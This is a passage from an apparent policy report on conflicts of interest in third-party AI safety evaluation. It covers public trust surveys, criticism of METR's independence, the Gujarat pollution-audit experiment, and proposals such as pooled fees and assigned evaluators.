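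Some laboratory experiments do find that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI evaluator's bias is more likely to be unconscious, and so harder for readers to spot. But evaluators also have more to lose than a student adviser who will never see the estimator again, and a nonprofit that discloses free computing credits has a weaker reason to exaggerate than an adviser paid for every high guess. The laboratory evidence is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but readers who don't know about the funding cannot allow for it.

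### Whom do people say they trust?

Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems or their developers against set criteria. Its proposal ended up in a California bill, according to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025). In August and September 2025, Fathom asked 2,036 people how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that 56 percent had a lot of trust or some trust in "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", compared with 50 percent for technology companies developing AI and 42 percent for federal agencies.

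Fathom found that trust in independent experts was 6 points higher than trust in industry, and only 1 point higher among Republicans. The share with a lot of trust was 22 percent for experts and 20 percent for companies. These gaps are too small to support Fathom's conclusion that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry". Fathom's wording also favoured the experts by describing them as independent and linking them to the public interest. Its summary gave trust in "the federal government" as 35 percent, but that figure was for elected officials in Washington, not federal agencies.

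Fathom's *AI Governance* states that the organisation is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. But Fathom has an interest in the policy it promotes, which a list of donors would not reveal. Another Fathom report, *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, found that 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. Most respondents had probably never heard of it before the survey, so the result depends heavily on how Fathom described it.

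Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 86 percent of American adults supported requiring AI developers to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Because the question mentions a drawback, it gives better evidence of support than asking whether safety is good. But it does not specify who would write the standards, test the models or pay. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) changed "standards" to "benchmarks", which in AI usually means sets of test questions.

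Neither Fathom nor Quinnipiac measured whether people would believe an evaluation less if they knew who had paid for it. They also didn't ask about any real evaluator, and someone who wants independent standards could still distrust a particular evaluator, such as METR.

Small differences in survey wording seem to change people's answers a lot. In Fathom's spring 2026 survey, 71 percent trusted independent experts and 61 percent trusted technology companies. A few months later, only 24 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll had some or a lot of trust in "the leaders of AI companies". Warnings about rogue AI agents that came out in between may explain some of the difference, but people may also trust a company to build safeguards and still dislike its chief executive.

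Other polls asked about governments and companies:

- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent, although people in Fathom's surveys trusted federal agencies less than companies.
- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43 percent thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.
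- Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "None of the above", and independent evaluators were not among the choices.
- USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reports that the share of people who trust federal agencies' information about the government fell from 18 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2026. If that distrust extends to AI, even careful government evaluations will convince few people.

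Verasight's question comes closest to showing that people take a source's interests into account, but it was about regulations, not test results. A pollster could adapt the experiment on doctors by showing everyone the same summary of an AI safety test and varying only who is said to have paid for it. One group would read that an AI company paid, a second that a foundation did, and a third that a government did, while a fourth would not be told who paid. With 400 people in each group, the pollster would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in belief between any two groups. The experiment would need 1,600 people in total, fewer than Fathom surveyed in 2025.

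### The attacks on METR

After Amodei called in September 2026 for evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, critics attacked METR's independence. Many pointed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways to do good and has long worried about AI. Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, called METR a "far-left Effective Altruism outfit" and alleged that the people involved included a former housemate of Amodei's.

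Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objected that METR's head had supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. In October, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) accused a wider network of donors, nonprofits and political groups of a premeditated effort to win support for laws to slow AI.

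Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives, who have influence over who gets the work, also thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

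METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and people who had worked at the companies were well suited to testing their models.

METR's first answer covers payments from companies, but not friendships or shares that a donor may own. Its second answer is good for the Hugging Face investigation, but not for METR's next investigation of OpenAI. The table sorts the complaints by the findings they could affect.

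| Complaint | Findings it could affect | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator's spouse is on the board of OpenAI's foundation | Future findings about OpenAI, towards leniency | Keeping that investigator off work on OpenAI |
| A donor may own Anthropic shares | Findings about Anthropic, towards leniency | Publishing the donor's holdings, and comparing METR's treatment of Anthropic and its competitors |
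| Staff share effective altruists' worries about AI | Choice of questions and reading of unclear evidence, towards alarm | Asking a sceptical team to examine the same evidence |
| METR's head has supported open borders | None about AI | Nothing, because it is irrelevant |
| RAND gets federal money | Perhaps joint work that judges federal policy | Stating who paid for each joint project |

Ties to Anthropic and beliefs about AI risk would often push METR in opposite directions. Bass's theory allows for bias either way, since a reassuring report would protect Anthropic's shares and a frightening one would advertise its products. If any finding would count as evidence of bias, the theory can't help readers decide which findings to doubt.

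### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask who funds its critics. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, had sued over OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to him at home. According to Calvin, OpenAI also wanted Encode's private messages about a California AI safety bill.

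Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, expressed unease publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, who could gain from blocking a competitor's plans. If he had secretly paid for the criticism, the court and the public would have wanted to know. But knowing who funded the criticism would not have settled whether OpenAI's restructuring was consistent with its duties as a charity, which people could judge from its legal filings and public promises. Encode's messages about a state bill had even less to do with that question. A small nonprofit must also spend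 time and pay legal fees to respond to a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide, and this may discourage other critics.

### When is a funding objection evidence?

An objection to an evaluator's funding is evidence when it identifies a finding the funder would want and a way the funder could have influenced it. The objection should make readers doubt findings that suit the funder, but not everything the evaluator publishes.

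Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent evaluator would call a safe model safe 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 20 percent of the time. If the evaluator reports that the model is safe, the reader should be 82 percent sure that it is (0.9/1.1). Now suppose company money makes the evaluator more lenient, so it would call a safe model safe 98 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 60 percent of the time. The same report should then leave the reader only 62 percent sure.

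If the evaluators call the model dangerous instead, the reader should be 89 percent sure that it is dangerous after the independent report and 95 percent sure after the lenient one. So a critic's belief that METR protects Anthropic should make the critic take METR more seriously when it reports that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold.

Funding matters less when outsiders can check the data and repeat the work. Anyone who suspects NIST of slanting its results against DeepSeek can download the models and run the public benchmarks. If they get the same scores, NIST's dependence on the commerce secretary is no longer a good reason to doubt them. Outsiders can't repeat NIST's programming test, which is private, so they have to trust the results it reports.

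Anthropic's cuts make METR's November assessment of the company harder to check. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so they have good reason to ask about its donors, friendships and access. The complaint about open borders is no more relevant to this assessment than to a test anyone could repeat.

Repeating a test will not reveal unasked questions or withheld results, so a critic can still fairly object to who chose the subject. Somebody also has to pay for the repeat, and readers can benefit from it without paying, as they can with the original test.

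## Which payment arrangements reduce the bias?

Auditors report more honestly when somebody checks their work and the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

### The Gujarat experiment

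Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees ($200–300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lowest prices, auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

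The experiment covered 473 factories near Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors by accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

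The colleges also repeated some readings at factories under the old system and found 56 percent of those readings within the legal limits, 29 percentage points fewer than auditors had reported. For soot and other fine particles, auditors reported that 73 percent of these factories were just under the limit, while the colleges found 19 percent there.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percentage points to 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories they were assigned, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

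Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution alone was not statistically significant.

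### Which of the changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped, because auditors under the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as accuracy pay began. But that comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the increase.

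The parts of the arrangement probably depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses who it is, the factory can look for a lenient one. If inspectors repeat some readings but factories still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still attract clients. And if an auditor gets a fixed fee but no inspectors repeat the readings, the auditor can keep the money without measuring anything.

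An AI evaluator profits from softening a report when r × V > e × C. In the earlier example, softening brought an expected gain of $400,000 and an expected loss of $200,000. If someone other than the company assigns evaluators, the company can't reward a mild report with another contract, so r falls to zero. If a second team repeats 20 percent of evaluations and catches softening half the time, e rises from 2 percent to at least 10 percent, and the expected loss rises to at least $1 million. Either change would make softening unprofitable in this example, but making both is safer because a company could still offer an assigned evaluator something else, such as consulting work or a job.

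AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings. The colleges used the same instruments and methods as the auditors. For AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two teams could both miss a dangerous ability, and pay based on accuracy would then reward them for agreeing. There are also far fewer organisations that can test the most capable AI models than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the experiment's first year. An evaluator can therefore expect to work with the same company again, no matter who makes the assignments.

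### A pooled fee for AI evaluations

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a similar system for AI. It would work in five steps:

1. **Charging companies.** A law would make frontier AI companies pay a fee in advance. The fee would follow a sliding scale and reflect how much work a company's models, and its changes to them, are likely to create. Businesses that use other companies' AI would contribute later.
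2. **Holding the money.** A fund administrator would collect the fees. It would sit within the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governance, with no role for AI companies or evaluators. A public body would approve its budget, and auditors would publish a yearly check of its accounts.
3. **Assigning the evaluator.** Licensed evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the test. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare the plans on quality first and cost second, and share out the work when several bidders qualified. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.
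4. **Paying for the work.** The administrator would pay when the evaluator finished collecting data, handed over its evidence and submitted its report. The evaluator would have to follow its plan or justify any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.
5. **Reviewing the work.** The licensing body would check some evaluations at random, along with the most important ones and any that drew credible complaints. It could order more tests at the evaluator's expense or withdraw its licence.

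The fund would also set aside money to repeat some tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block the repeats. If the fund bought 50 evaluations a year at $1 million each, repeating 20 percent of them, as in Gujarat, would add $10 million to the $50 million bill.

Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators whose work passed review would have a better chance of future assignments, though they do not propose paying for accuracy. To get those assignments, an evaluator would want to please the committee and the licensing body instead of the company. That is an improvement as long as those bodies want accurate reports.

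Under the fee arrangement, regulators, courts and the company would see the full findings, but the public would get only an assurance statement and anonymous, combined results. A statement that a model met the standard would be more believable if the company had not chosen the evaluator, but outside researchers still couldn't check the reasoning behind it.

### Other ways to separate the payer from the evaluator

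The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposed a federal clearinghouse that would license auditors and assign them to companies. Unlike Kalkar and colleagues' fee, its industry fee would be optional. Congress might accept an optional fee more readily, but the companies with the most to hide could stay out. If four of ten companies knew they had serious weaknesses and refused to join, the clearinghouse would audit the other six and find little wrong. It could reduce this problem by publishing a list of members, so that customers could ask the missing companies why they hadn't joined.

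*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and replace any that had worked with one company for a set period. Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Companies may care more about losing the choice of evaluator.

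Taxpayers could pay instead. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would give classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they could not depend on AI companies for income. The estimated cost is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. This arrangement would remove the companies' influence, but the public would learn nothing from the tests because the centres would send classified reports to the government.

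The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to be accurate that a hired auditor lacks. This works less well for the worst disasters, because an insurer with $1 billion of capital would lose no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one. Insurers also have little reason to publish what they learn, because competitors could use it to set their own prices.

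| Proposal | Who pays? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Can a company refuse to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fee | AI companies | A committee | No |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Companies that join | The clearinghouse | Yes |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | AI companies, possibly with donors | The fund | Yes |
| Federally funded research centres | Taxpayers | The Defense Department | Yes |
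| Institute for Law & AI's insurance requirement | AI companies, through premiums | The insurer | No |

A mixed system could measure the bias as well as reduce it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let developers choose some of their licensed verifiers and have the government assign others. If both kinds tested the same model, researchers could compare their results. If the chosen verifiers reported fewer problems year after year, the gap would be a direct estimate of what the companies gained by choosing, much as comparing bond ratings showed the effect of charging issuers.

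### Rules for auditors whom companies still hire

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends less drastic rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people who moved between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before working on related audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but its main safeguards could work while companies still pay them.

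A group of AI evaluators published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it advises that people take no part in evaluating a company if they or an immediate relative own shares in it. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

Each rule would prevent some conflicts of interest and miss others. The rule on shares would exclude an evaluator married to an Anthropic shareholder, but not one whose largest donor owned Anthropic shares. The ban on selling advice would stop Accenture from advising Anthropic, but not from earning fees by helping other businesses adopt AI. A waiting period would have applied to the Anthropic employee who recently left for METR, but it would also keep some of the best-qualified people out of a small field.

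AVERI, the nonprofit that led *Frontier AI Auditing*, has its own conflicts of interest to disclose. Its funders include Fathom, Coefficient Giving and an AI insurance business, the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An insurer could gain from a rule requiring AI companies to prove their safety. AVERI has also accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies; METR refuses such donations. Readers can consider these conflicts but still have to judge the paper's arguments for themselves.

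### What happened when other industries paid

*Frontier AI Auditing* and Kalkar and colleagues both look to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The PCAOB licenses and inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Those companies must fund the PCAOB, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

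But the fee pays only for the inspectors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the SEC supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in force that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. In 2023, two decades after the PCAOB began, its inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately look at risky ones.

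Inspection plans can also leak. The audit firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle a case that included this misconduct. The visits in Gujarat would have achieved much less if auditors had known which factories the colleges would visit. An AI fund would need to keep its inspection list secret, and a waiting period for departing staff would help.

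The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a better model for research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund it, usually in about equal shares. One committee chooses the studies and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the sponsors. In its best-known project, the institute reanalyzed research that linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry groups had challenged the research, and in 2000 the institute's team largely confirmed it. Both sides found the result hard to dismiss because both had funded the institute.

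That project took about three years. By Kalkar and colleagues' figures, leading AI companies release a new model roughly every two months, so an equally long reanalysis of one model would appear about 18 releases later. The institute would be a good template for slower questions, such as whether chatbots make people lonelier. It also depends on two sponsors, and would lose about half its budget if either left.

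Companies that fund a regulator can ask for something in return, as drug-review fees show. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and these now cover about two-thirds of the cost of reviewing medicines. Kalkar and colleagues offer this arrangement as a model because the companies pay and the FDA decides. But the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review drugs. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a review deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. FDA economists disputed their data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AI companies would want fast reviews even more than drug companies do, and an AI fund should not have to bargain with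 them over deadlines to keep its income.

The FDA's fees also don't stop drug companies from designing and paying for most of the trials that the agency reviews, so the companies can still choose a weak comparison. An AI fund that paid experts only to read companies' own risk reports would have the same problem.

A regulator doesn't need a fund to stop companies from choosing the reviewers they pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. This could be a quick way to start in AI, provided that the regulator makes the appointment. The British rules also allow the firm to appoint the expert, which would bring back the risk of bias.

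### What the new laws change

American states have started to regulate AI evaluators, but most of the new rules cover who is qualified to evaluate, not who chooses the evaluator. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets evaluators apply to the state for recognition as independent verification organisations. They have to show expertise, independence and documented methods, and will need the state's approval by 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law does not require any AI company to use one. A separate law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

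Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier AI developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year. This guarantees work for auditors, but it does not make the audits honest. Gujarat could close a factory and cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, and factories responded by buying cheap, false ones. Illinois could also end up with false audits if AI companies can choose any qualified auditor and nobody repeats the tests.

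The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties, would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. It was still a bill when Kalkar and colleagues reviewed it in November. A discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would put the department's AI testing centre in charge of licensing. Verifiers would report serious failures to the US attorney general and participating states, who could then go to court, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

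In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) welcome the FRONTIER bill because it would create a market for independent verification, but they do not discuss who should pay the verifiers. (Freedman runs Fathom, which has promoted this model for two years.) A market helps if verifiers compete to find problems, but if AI companies are the customers, verifiers may compete to please them instead. Licensing would exclude the worst verifiers, but a company could still pick the most lenient of the rest.

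Lawmakers could fix this by adding a provision that the licensing body assigns the verifier and the company pays a standard fee. Kalkar and colleagues urge lawmakers to make companies pay without letting them choose the verifier.

### What can cheaper measures achieve?

Donors, evaluators and AI companies can adopt several cheaper measures without a new law. The table compares these measures with a pooled fee and assigned evaluators.

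| Measure | Biased choice of questions | Choice of a lenient evaluator | Softened findings | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing who paid | Warns readers | Warns readers | Warns readers | No effect |
| Registering tests in advance | Shows what nobody tested | Shows how many evaluators a company used | Makes it harder to change the comparison later | Shows that a result is missing |
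| Fixed publication rights | No effect | No effect | Stops the company from editing conclusions | Prevents most of it |
| General support | Gives the recipient more choice | No effect | Helps if the grant is long | Helps if the grant is long |
| Several funders | Helps if they have different interests | No effect | Helps if they would react differently | Helps if they would react differently |
| Pooled fee and assigned evaluator | Little effect | Prevents it | Removes the main reward | Depends on publication rights |

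Disclosure is the cheapest and weakest of these, and in some experiments it made advisers exaggerate more.

Registration reduces the bias more, because it can reveal tests that a company would prefer to hide. Before testing began, the evaluator would record in a public registry the model, the tasks, the comparison and the result that would count as dangerous. If a company hired five evaluators and published only the best score, readers would see all five entries and could correct for most of the bias.

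Companies might still leave registered tests unpublished, as happened with many registered antidepressant trials. A company could also test its model privately first and register only the tests it expected the model to pass. Registration will therefore work best for outside evaluators, especially if customers and regulators ignore safety scores from unregistered tests.

Publication rights would cover what registration does not. A contract could give the company 30 days to correct errors and fix weaknesses, after which the evaluator could publish without permission. The company could still remove real trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but it would have to mark each cut. Together, the two measures would make results much harder to withhold. Neither needs new institutions, so AI companies that want people to believe their evaluations have little excuse for waiting.

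General support and having several funders protect evaluators that depend on donations, but they do less to widen the range of questions evaluators study when the donors share the same worries. Coefficient Giving's rule of donating its shares in AI companies does not widen that range either.

### Could someone capture the fund?

AI companies would have good reasons to influence a fund that decides who inspects them, and so would politicians. Pooling also means that influencing one fund could bias every report. Suppose ten companies each hire their own evaluator, and each evaluator independently has a 30 percent chance of being biased. On average three reports will be biased, but the chance that all ten are is only about 6 in a million. If one fund assigns every evaluator, and there is a 10 percent chance that companies or politicians gain control of it and bias every report, the average falls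 to one biased report in ten. But the chance that all ten are biased rises to 10 percent, and then there would be no unbiased report to contradict them.

Donors should therefore keep paying for evaluators outside the fund, even if the fund works well. METR could disagree with an official evaluator, as it has with Anthropic, if it still had access.

The fund's governance also matters. An article in Lawfare argues that the most important decision about an industry-funded overseer may be who sits on its board. It recommends that members serve staggered terms of more than four years and that only the board be able to remove them. Political interference is also a risk. The federal bills would put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing. Staff at the department's AI testing centre already report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Federation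 of American Scientists says recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent.

As another safeguard, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests paying for safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry. A company that helps define "safe" can make every later test easier to pass, even if the evaluator is honest. AI companies could still pay for the tests.

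### Does random assignment waste expertise?

A pollution auditor can measure the same chemicals at most factories, but a specialist in biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks, so assigning evaluators entirely at random would produce some bad tests. The committee can avoid this by listing the evaluators qualified for each subject and choosing among them at random. If one of five listed evaluators is lenient, a company that can choose will hire it every time, while a random draw will select it 20 percent of the time. With only two on the list, the figure rises to 50 percent, so the method works poorly until more organisations can do the work. Part of the fund could pay to train new evaluators, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

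Evaluators also learn about a company by working with it. METR spent 27 person-weeks on one question at Anthropic, and a newcomer would have needed longer. Auditors in Gujarat visited each factory for only about a day in each of three seasons, so replacing them meant losing less knowledge. An AI fund could keep the same evaluator at a company for two or three years and then assign a new one. The company would have no say in whether the evaluator stayed, so the evaluator could get to know the company without needing to please it, although friendships could still form.

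### Who would pay for unpopular questions?

A compulsory fee pays for the tests lawmakers ask for. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, legislators would decide which risks need independent evaluation, and evaluators could not add their own. Illinois's law and the two federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks, which donors and governments already favour. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people and do more to protect AI companies than the public.

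The fund could set aside part of its income for questions that no funder requested. If it received $100 million a year, 5 percent would be $5 million, about as much as the AI companies' shared safety fund gave to its 11 listed projects. Researchers, trade unions, patients' groups and others could submit questions, and a committee like the Health Effects Institute's could be allowed to reject only those that no study could answer. If too many remained, the fund could choose among them by lottery. Some of the chosen questions would prove unimportant, but neither the companies nor the largest donors would have decided in advance which ones those were.
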